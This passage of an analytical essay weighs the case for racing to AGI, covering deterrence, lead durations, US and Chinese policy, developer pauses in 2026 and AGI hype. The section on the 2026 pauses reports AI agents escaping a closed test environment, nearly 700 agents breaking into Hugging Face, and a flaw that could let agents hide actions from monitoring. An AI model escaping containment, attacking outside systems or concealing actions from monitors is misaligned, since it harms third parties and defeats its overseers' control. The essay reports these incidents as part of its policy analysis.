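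The leader would find it hard to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They think this mutual vulnerability already exists and could delay superintelligence even without a treaty. To prevent misunderstandings, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services, and state in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project.

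If they are right, being close to AGI makes a country a target, and a lead is worth much less than the racing argument assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising but expect it to slow progress, not stop it permanently. They also warn that it could lead to war. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could only threaten missile strikes.

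Deterrence also requires rivals to notice the danger in time. A nuclear launch is easy to see, but a developer could hand its research to AI by changing the software in a data centre that has been running for years. If the decisive improvement took six weeks and foreign spies took two months to discover it, deterrence would fail. Inspections could help, but governments willing to accept them would already have much of what they needed for the agreement that Katzke and Futerman recommend.

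### Whether power goes to the inventor

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from economic history that the countries that gain most from a major technology are those that spread it widely, which aren't always those that lead in inventing it. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals. But the United States became the leading industrial power, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and spread machine tools through many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. The United States stayed ahead because its businesses made wider use of computers.

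Katzke and Futerman draw on Ding's work with Allan Dafoe to suggest that if AI improves gradually, a country can stay competitive without being at the frontier. They think that with AGI, unlike superintelligence, a country might gain an advantage by using it throughout the economy rather than by developing it first. A government that accepted this would worry less about reaching AGI a few months sooner and more about training people, supplying electricity and helping ordinary firms use it.

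Believers in a decisive advantage can reasonably reply that AI, unlike a machine tool, might take over the research that improves it, and that a developer could use it for this without selling it to any factory. A superhuman hacking system could also do enormous damage from one building. Ding's examples are therefore strong evidence about AI as an economic technology but much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. They also come from only a few industrial revolutions, so even the economic pattern could have exceptions.

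### How long leads have lasted

So far, leads in AI have been short. Epoch AI counted 17 changes in the top place among AI models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the leaders. ChinaTalk estimated the gap between Chinese and American developers at six to seven months.

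These figures weaken the case for racing on safety grounds. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead it can use for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical moment. He thinks a lead of two months, unlike one of two years, would leave no margin. The seven-week lead is even shorter than that. The American lead over China is longer, but an American company that paused for six months would use up nearly all of it, and its American competitors would probably overtake it long before then. The country could use its lead for safety only if its companies slowed down together.

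The same figures can't rule out a lasting lead after AI takes over research, because they come from a period when people still directed most of it. Followers have been able to hire the leader's staff, read published papers and learn from the models it released. A leader whose AI did the research would have fewer staff for rivals to hire, and it could keep its best model private. If ChinaTalk is right, losing access to American models and techniques would roughly double China's lag. The leader's computing power would also matter more, since whoever had the most chips could run the most AI researchers.

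Short leads could matter more if research sped up. If it went ten times faster, a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of progress at today's pace, and a four-month lead would equal more than three years. Whether that would be enough to dominate a rival depends on how quickly the leader could turn research into weapons or successful cyberattacks, and past model rankings provide no evidence about that.

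Rankings of public models may also not show the change if it happens. A developer that kept its most capable system for its own research could fall to third place in the rankings even as its actual lead grew. Better evidence would come from comparing the most advanced internal systems at several companies to see whether the gaps between them widened as AI did more of the research.

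## Whether governments and companies are racing to AGI

According to the fifth premise of the racing argument, rivals are trying to build AGI first and will not stop. But people use the phrase "AI race" for three different competitions:

- Companies compete to sell AI, so they release models quickly and cut prices.
- Countries compete to adopt AI, putting it to work in factories, hospitals and armies sooner than others do.
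- Some developers, and perhaps some governments, compete to build AGI before anyone else.

Only competition to build AGI supports the premise. A country loses money if its citizens prefer a foreign chatbot or its factories are slow to use AI, but it can catch up later by buying or copying what others have.

Most of the usual evidence doesn't distinguish a race to AGI from competition to sell AI or to use it more widely. A huge data centre could serve customers, run a tax office's software or train AGI. Stated goals and what governments fund are more useful evidence. The strongest evidence would be a developer or government giving up sales or wider use of AI to reach AGI sooner.

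### What Washington has asked for

The clearest official call for a race to AGI comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a priority rating that would make suppliers fill the project's orders before ordinary ones.

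In the commission's definition, AGI is "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would not meet the second standard. The report's key findings give little reason to hurry. They put the United States ahead in AI models, computing power and advanced chips, and describe China's success as mixed. They mention Chinese work on advanced models and military AI, but no Chinese AGI programme.

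Congress did not have to follow this advice, and the White House's main AI plan has a different aim. The July 2025 plan, titled "Winning the Race", describes winning as having the world's largest AI ecosystem, which would let the US set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It proposes to export American chips, models and software as packages to allies, and it identifies slow adoption by large organisations as a bottleneck. In November 2025 Donald Trump signed an order for a "Genesis Mission". The order compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose was to apply AI to scientific research.

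In speeches, officials have sounded more like the commission. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and said that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment (AI whose aims don't quite match its users'). Vance's fear is about domination, so it fits a race to AGI. Hegseth was ordering the armed forces to adopt existing AI rather than to build AGI, but his willingness to accept imperfectly aligned AI is the kind of corner-cutting that race models predict.

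### What Beijing has asked for

China's most important recent plan is also about adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published opinions on an "AI Plus" initiative covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The target is for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan also includes developing stronger basic models, but sets no date for AGI. A few months earlier Xi Jinping had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, that AI development should be oriented towards application.

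Beijing has shown some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI, which official translations often give as "artificial general intelligence". But *tongyong* can also mean "general-purpose", so the phrase covers anything from a versatile chatbot to a machine that can do every job. An American analyst who always translates it as AGI will read many documents as AGI policy when they may be about ordinary language models.

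Chinese companies are more explicit about their aims. DeepSeek aims to create the first true AGI, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. jacquesthibs reported an impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, but Wu's speech is evidence against it. However, Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu had a commercial reason to predict enormous demand for it.

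Analysts disagree about how much the state shares these ambitions. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University, who study Chinese-language research papers, argue that China is seeking general AI by several routes, including systems modelled on the brain and robots that learn from the physical world. If they are right, someone who watches only language models could miss a Chinese breakthrough. Other analysts think the state's emphasis on applying AI reflects its real priorities. The AI Plus targets support this view, because officials who must report on adoption have reason to spend their budgets on it.

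A secret programme could exist alongside the public one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that they were working on a bomb. By contrast, leading Chinese developers have released many of their best models for anyone to download. This is only weak evidence that Beijing is not running a Manhattan Project for AGI, because a company that is behind gains users by giving models away and could stop once it was ahead.

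### Race talk and the missile gap

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, distinguished the danger of talking about an AI race from the dangers of being in one and of somebody winning it. Talk alone can do harm because officials who believe they are in a race may treat safety rules as a handicap and foreign researchers as enemies. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI as a shared project instead.

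In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, calling the race between the US and China for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He thinks the idea distorts what China is doing and could become true if enough people act on it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research he co-wrote, describes how technology companies have promoted the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, used the risk of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* adds that the story makes AI companies look too strategically important to fail. The companies' interest in the claim is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the claim false.

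Critics often compare the AI race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence analysts estimated that it could soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four. The United States was already ahead, yet it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union expanded its force during the 1960s and had more intercontinental missiles than the US by about 1970.

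The missile gap comparison usefully shows that a government can build up its forces against an imaginary lead and end up with a real competitor. But it is weak in another respect, because the missile gap was a mistake about numbers, which photographs could correct. Nobody seriously disputes that Chinese developers are within about a year of American ones. The dispute is over what Beijing intends to do with AI, and satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what is being trained there.

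### The evidence for real rivalry

The best argument against Ó hÉigeartaigh starts with what governments do. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was those restrictions, not money. China has spent heavily on making its own chips and has reportedly advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the US. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the rivalry is close enough to limit cooperation. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he argues that the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

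All this shows that the two governments are rivals in AI, but it is weaker evidence that they are racing to AGI. The first broad chip controls came nearly two months before ChatGPT, when few officials were discussing AGI, and their stated targets included military systems and supercomputers. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government would be unlikely to allow such sales to its rival if it believed that a few months' lead in AGI would decide who ruled the world.

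Still, a race to AGI doesn't require a government plan. If private developers are racing and their governments refuse to restrain them, AGI could arrive just as fast as it would under one. Companies' behaviour therefore matters more to the fifth premise than the wording of official documents.

### How companies compete

In late 2025 four American developers released leading models within 25 days: xAI's Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and told staff to put improving ChatGPT ahead of other projects. The quick releases and the emergency over a consumer product are signs of competition to sell AI, but they don't show that any of the four developers was closer to AGI or hurrying to reach it.

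Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is better evidence of pressure on development itself. In 2023 the company had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Its revised policy dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It used the racing argument to justify the change, saying that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

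### The pauses of 2026

Despite that policy, developers held back several models or training runs in 2026:

| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | February to June |
| OpenAI | Some of the later training of its newest models | Two weeks, announced in August |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
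| Anthropic | The main training run for its next model | At least six weeks, November to January |

OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its closed test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In that July incident, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused again after another escape in September. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses that they had found in an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the safeguards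 on its products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident had forced it. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, the delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. It is also nearly as long as the seven weeks a model typically stays in first place. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that Anthropic lost less than six weeks of progress because smaller research projects continued. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving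 its models to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow.

In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches doubts that the delay deserves much credit. Outsiders never saw the original start date and can't check the new one. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in October, in the risk section of its investor documents, which said the purpose was to protect the model from theft. That purpose is compatible with racing, since a developer loses its lead if a rival steals its model. But Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in investor documents carries legal risk.

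The Mythos delay is a harder case for anyone who thinks that competition makes restraint impossible. It lasted about four months, and Amodei said it had probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of several months. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. Its shares also rose on the day it announced the six-week training delay. A major stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't prove that investors approve of delays, but it does suggest that this one didn't alarm them.

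These cases show that some developers can slow down at least somewhat, but they don't show that one could stop for a year, which is longer than any lead one American company is known to have over another.

### Calls for a common pace

In July 2026, 1,171 staff of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, warned in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to control the results. They said that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down together, in case it is needed, but they didn't ask anyone to stop.

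On 12 September Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that an earlier pause would have been pointless because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He proposed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic adopted the first step immediately.

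Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest American developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for each new model, saw no need to slow down, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Connor Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

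Competition law is another obstacle to slowing down, because a court might treat rivals that agreed to develop more slowly as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Congress could remove this obstacle by passing a law.

It had not done so by December. The developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation with compulsory risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford the fixed costs of compliance and small ones couldn't. Amodei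 wants the rules to cover only the most powerful models and those close behind, but he would let a regulator decide which models those are.

### What a speed limit would do

Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly better model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares this wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running away. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day waiting period on itself, with an exemption for safety work.

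An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every 120 days, and each new model makes research 30% faster than the one before. With no waiting period, it does 156 days' worth of research at the old speed in that time (120 × 1.3). With a wait of w days, it does:

w + 1.3 × (120 − w)

For 14 days that comes to about 152, a loss of less than 3%. For 60 days it is 138, a loss of 12%, and for 90 days it is 129, a loss of 17%. Anthropic's present rule would therefore barely slow this developer, and even the strictest version Amodei suggests would slow it only moderately. The effect would be larger if new models came out more often or brought a bigger speed-up, which is when the danger would be greatest.

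### Whether rivals used the time

If the racing argument is right, we should expect other developers to take advantage when one slows down. Some did keep releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's second pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which is not a strong source. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, when, by its own account, it was already delaying its next training run.

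None of these launches shows that any company sped up in response to OpenAI's pause. Developers spend months training and testing a model before they release it, so Anthropic must have begun work on Opus 5.5 well before OpenAI paused. The dates when rivals started or enlarged their training runs would be better evidence, but companies keep those private. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in October, a month after its chief executive asked the industry to slow down, is more revealing. METR considered AI's help with research the most important cause, and that doesn't depend on what OpenAI was doing.

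### The dialogue with China

After a summit in September, the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while China's State Council calls them an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to replace the term AI, which he dislikes, so the American name is no evidence that either government has a policy on superintelligence in the technical sense of machines far beyond human ability.

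The next exchange was due by November. On 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that this work had begun. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. VOA's experts describe modest goals, such as deciding which accidents are serious enough to report. An AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a hospital would be one candidate. The channel resembles the telephone and telex links that nuclear powers set up to prevent accidental war. Those links made the nuclear arms race safer but did not end it. Nothing the two governments have announced would limit how capable either country's AI becomes.

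Amodei still opposes a full stop. In his November essay he calls pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down only within that lead can't be enough. He proposes that the US pause as soon as possible to show it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, the US would resume, but only as fast as it needed to avoid losing.

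Lifland's plan would directly test the fifth premise. Gao Wen's answer that development is "paramount" suggests that Beijing might refuse, but he was responding to speeches by American executives, not to a government offer that included inspections and a real American pause. Washington has made no such offer, so the claim that China would not stop remains a prediction.

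## What developers say about AGI and what they gain by it

The racing argument relies partly on claims by companies that gain when people believe them. A developer that convinces investors that AGI is near can buy more chips, and one that convinces officials that its rivals won't stop may escape regulation. Claims that benefit a developer can still be true, but the benefit is a good reason to ask whether developers believe what they say. Many emails between OpenAI's founders became public after one of them, Elon Musk, sued the company, and they provide some evidence of what the founders believed privately.

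### What the founders wanted

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the exchange. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-style rewards for the staff if the project succeeded. A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI".

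In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The following year two of his OpenAI co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, used the same argument against him. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they warned him his proposed role could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reasoned that if he feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might become a dictator, OpenAI shouldn't create a structure in which Musk could become one.

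The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 had a more technical reason for building advanced AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing proof will probably have to come from experiments on them. Anthropic therefore wanted a safety-minded developer at the frontier, but admitted that this could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

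This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to the best models, but they may not have to work for a company that builds them. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees, which Amodei proposed in September 2026, could do some of this research without adding another competitor. Anthropic could reply that some safety research requires changing how a model is trained, which is hard to do from outside. But a developer slightly behind the leader could do most of that research. Anthropic did something like this in 2022, when it says it trained the first version of Claude and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it.

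By January 2025, Altman sounded much more certain than either company's founding documents. He wrote in *Reflections* that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). He gave no definition, method or date, so an outsider can't tell whether he meant that OpenAI had all the necessary ideas or only that it expected its existing methods to keep working. He also admitted that the founders had not foreseen having to build products or needing "such a crazy amount of capital".

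### Inevitable, better built by us, and worth the cost

Altman argued in his first email that nobody can prevent AGI, so a responsible group should build it before a less responsible one does. Developers have repeated this argument ever since. Anthropic allowed that progress "might slow or halt", but it also concluded that people like its founders should be at the frontier.

Each group that acts on this reasoning makes AGI harder to prevent. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they distrusted Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each new company hired researchers, raised money and gave the others another rival. At most one of them can be the best company to build AGI first, so most of the people who have made this argument for their own company must be wrong.

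Developers also promise that the benefits will justify building AGI. Altman wrote that superintelligence could "massively increase abundance and prosperity", and Hassabis has spoken of curing terrible diseases and finding new sources of energy. These are reasons to want AGI at some point, but a case for racing needs reasons to want it sooner. If AGI would cure a disease, the loss from a year's delay is the people who die of the disease in that year, not everyone the cure would ever save. That loss could still be enormous, and it has to be compared with how much safer another year of research would make AGI.

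### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

A forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues explain that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Investors who believe AGI is near pay for more computing power, developers use it to train better models, and those models make the next forecast more believable.

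Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times as much computation as today's models, and the amount a dollar buys doubles every year as chips and algorithms improve. If budgets stay the same, a developer reaches AGI in ten years, because ten doublings multiply computation by 1,024. But if a forecast of AGI in five years persuades investors to double budgets every year as well, computation grows fourfold a year and the developer reaches AGI in five. Either a ten-year or a five-year forecast could therefore come true, depending on which one investors believed.

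However, belief can't make every forecast come true. If AGI actually needs a million times as much computation, then after five years the developer will have only a thousandth of what it needs. Getting the rest would take another five years at the same pace, and an annual budget of $1 billion would by then have grown to about $1 trillion. Investors might well give up before that, and the missed forecast could make it harder to raise money again.

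Parts of this loop appear in the developers' own accounts. Anthropic writes that its founders' work on scaling laws helped to justify training GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. They had predicted that a larger model would be better, and OpenAI paid to test the prediction. In the emails, Musk's worries about DeepMind also led him to push for more spending. When Brockman asked in February 2016 whether to raise pay offers, Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

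The best-known self-fulfilling forecast in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Sarma and colleagues quote his later remark that such a trend, once established, "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows that it will fall behind if it doesn't keep to the trend. The American chip industry used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments plan together. A supplier could spend years developing a machine for chips that didn't exist yet, because it had a good idea of when chipmakers would need it.

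Forecasts of AGI can't coordinate an industry the way Moore's law did. Anyone can count the components on a chip, so a company that missed its target would know within a couple of years, but people disagree about how to measure progress towards AGI. Chip engineers also knew that their next step was, roughly, to make the components smaller. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, developers can't schedule it on a roadmap. METR's time horizons are a closer match for Moore's law, because researchers measure them every few months and developers can aim for the next doubling, but nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI.

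Moore's law also shows that shared belief can't always sustain a trend. In a lecture reported by R&D World, Gary Marcus said that scaling laws are empirical observations like Moore's law, "and Moore's Law ran out". Whether or not it has run out completely, progress slowed as components approached the size of a few atoms, even though the whole industry wanted it to continue.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a warning that AGI is two years away persuades governments to restrict training, AGI may take ten years, and the warning will look mistaken. The AI Futures Project would presumably welcome that outcome, since its members want developers to pause or slow down.

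### The critics of AGI hype

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that AGI has attracted "deep hype", which doesn't fade as ordinary hype does when a product disappoints people. It lasts because its promises are so grand, vague and distant that people can hardly check them. If nobody has settled what AGI is, what it will be used for or when it will arrive, developers can revise the promise whenever it fails. The paper adds that venture capitalists have a reason to encourage such promises, because they look for companies that could grow enormously, even if most of them fail.

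Belsunces Gonçalves supports this with statements by developers and with the money that followed, including the $40 billion that OpenAI set out to raise in 2025 while researchers still disagreed about what AGI was. This evidence shows that vague promises and huge investments can exist together, but not that investors paid because of the promises, since OpenAI also had hundreds of millions of users and fast-growing revenue. He also claims that changes in predicted AGI dates often reflect funding cycles, but he doesn't compare the dates with any funding rounds or explain how he chose the developers' statements. He sometimes treats AGI as technically unfeasible, although he also acknowledges that researchers disagree about this.

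His theory is also very hard to refute. Both warnings and promises count as hype, as do predictions that AGI is near, because they create urgency, and predictions that it is far away, because nobody can check them. If every statement fits the theory, no statement can be evidence for it. Some developers have also given dates that people will soon be able to check, such as Shane Legg's even chance of AGI by 2028.

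The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, focuses more on how people use the idea of AGI in political debates. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that could solve any problem seems more important than every other goal. Its best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use. He argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so it is better to build the data centres and hope AI solves it.

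By making the promised benefit large enough, an advocate can justify almost any expense, however unlikely success may be. A 1% chance of a benefit worth $1,000 trillion has an expected value of $10 trillion, which is more than any data centre costs. A warning of human extinction can outweigh other considerations in the same way. An advocate has no basis for claiming that a particular data centre is worth its cost without saying how much it changes the chance of success and what else the money could do.

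AI Now's evidence about the developers is weaker. It writes that AI companies "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", but the essay it cites, Altman's *Reflections*, gives no date for AGI. It also draws a lesson from the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the American government spent $1 billion on advanced AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and did not get the results it planned. That is a useful warning about racing, but one programme's failure can't show that a different one will fail 40 years later. The OpenAI emails better support AI Now's claim that people worried about existential risk have sped up the industry, because Musk's fear of DeepMind helped to create DeepMind's most important competitor.

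In a 2025 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compared AGI to a conspiracy theory. He argued that both are flexible enough to survive when events don't go as believers expect. He drew on the history of the term and on interviews, which are good evidence of how the belief spread from a small group of enthusiasts to the heads of large companies, but true beliefs can spread that way too. The comparison is a reason to ask believers what would change their minds, but it doesn't show that AGI is impossible.

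### Reasons to think developers are sincere

Forecasts made before there was much money to raise are evidence that developers didn't invent short timelines for fundraising. Legg made his forecast in 2011, about three years before Google bought DeepMind, and gave the same date in 2023. The early OpenAI emails are less clear evidence because companies were already competing hard for AI researchers, though Altman recalls that very few people cared about AGI at the time. Brockman listed a researcher who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, and OpenAI added $100,000 to each founding employee's salary the day after its launch.

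Developers also publish warnings that could hurt them. In a framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and disclose incidents. These rules would cost Anthropic money, although smaller competitors might find them harder to afford. A warning can also be good advertising, because it suggests that the company's product is powerful. Delaying a model is more convincing evidence of sincerity than a warning, since the company loses sales or part of its lead.

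Independent forecasters have also moved their dates earlier, which suggests that developers are responding to something real. But Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. The AI Impacts surveys provide better support, because most of the thousands of academics and other researchers who responded have less to gain from OpenAI's success.

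The critics also have interests. Marcus, who calls the investment in AGI a "trillion dollar bet" on a mistake, has argued for decades that AI needs a different design. He also once sold an AI company to Uber. Belsunces Gonçalves is helping to establish an academic field called hype studies, whose members have a professional reason to find hype. The critics could still be right despite these interests, as could Altman despite OpenAI's need for money.

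### Whether the story changes with the audience

A more direct approach is to look for patterns we would expect if a developer were saying whatever was useful, such as its dates for AGI getting closer when it needs money. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round nine days later. Counting 3,000 days from then gives late 2032, a date unlikely to have been chosen to hurry investors, although the timing of the statement looks suspicious.

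Altman has also tried to dampen excitement about AGI. Two weeks after *Reflections*, rumours spread that OpenAI had already achieved AGI or something beyond it, and Altman told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold, as Fortune (2025) reported. The next day he was at the White House for the announcement of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. If he had wanted only to excite investors, he would have had good reason to let the rumours continue. He may also have been protecting OpenAI from disappointment when its next model came out.

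Two cases can't settle the question, especially since OpenAI raises money so often that Altman says almost everything close to a funding round. A systematic study would collect every dated statement by the main developers, record the audience and the definition of AGI, and compare statements made shortly before funding rounds with the rest. The definition matters because the dates Belsunces Gonçalves lists refer variously to AGI, superintelligence and Amodei's "powerful AI", so some apparent changes in the forecasts aren't changes of mind.

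Changing the definition can also make a modest claim sound dramatic. When Jensen Huang said in 2026 that AGI had been achieved, he meant an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. R&D World reports that he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Many people who saw only the headline would have thought he meant much more.

### Whether private words match public ones

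The OpenAI emails make it possible to compare what the founders told one another with what they wrote for everyone else:

| Subject | In private | In text meant for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | To "create the first general AI" | To advance AI for humanity's benefit, with no mention of being first |
| Control of AI | Better for "someone other than Google" to build it | AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few" |
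| Nonprofit structure | Musk suggested an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit | Musk's draft praised the freedom from having to make a profit |
| Openness | Sharing everything is right for now "for recruitment purposes", but less so later | Giving research away is best for now, but perhaps not later if it is dangerous |

The public texts in the last column are drafts of OpenAI's announcement and Brockman's proposed answers to a *Wired* fact-checker. They mostly match the private messages. The founders did worry about one company controlling AGI, and Altman was still using this justification in a private text to Musk in February 2023 (Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman texts Elon Musk*, 2026). But the public texts omit the less attractive parts of the messages, such as the aim of being first and the usefulness of openness for hiring.

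Altman's plans for regulation were both sincere and strategic. He told Musk that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", then suggested delaying a public letter on the subject until the new organisation was under way, because he expected more people to support the letter then.

Private messages aren't always candid, either. In 2015 Altman was asking Musk for money and support, and he knew that Musk was afraid of AI, so his emails were partly a sales pitch. The two sides in a lawsuit also chose most of the messages that are now public. Perhaps the most revealing message is from Brockman and Sutskever, who asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" because they still weren't sure after working closely with him for about two years.

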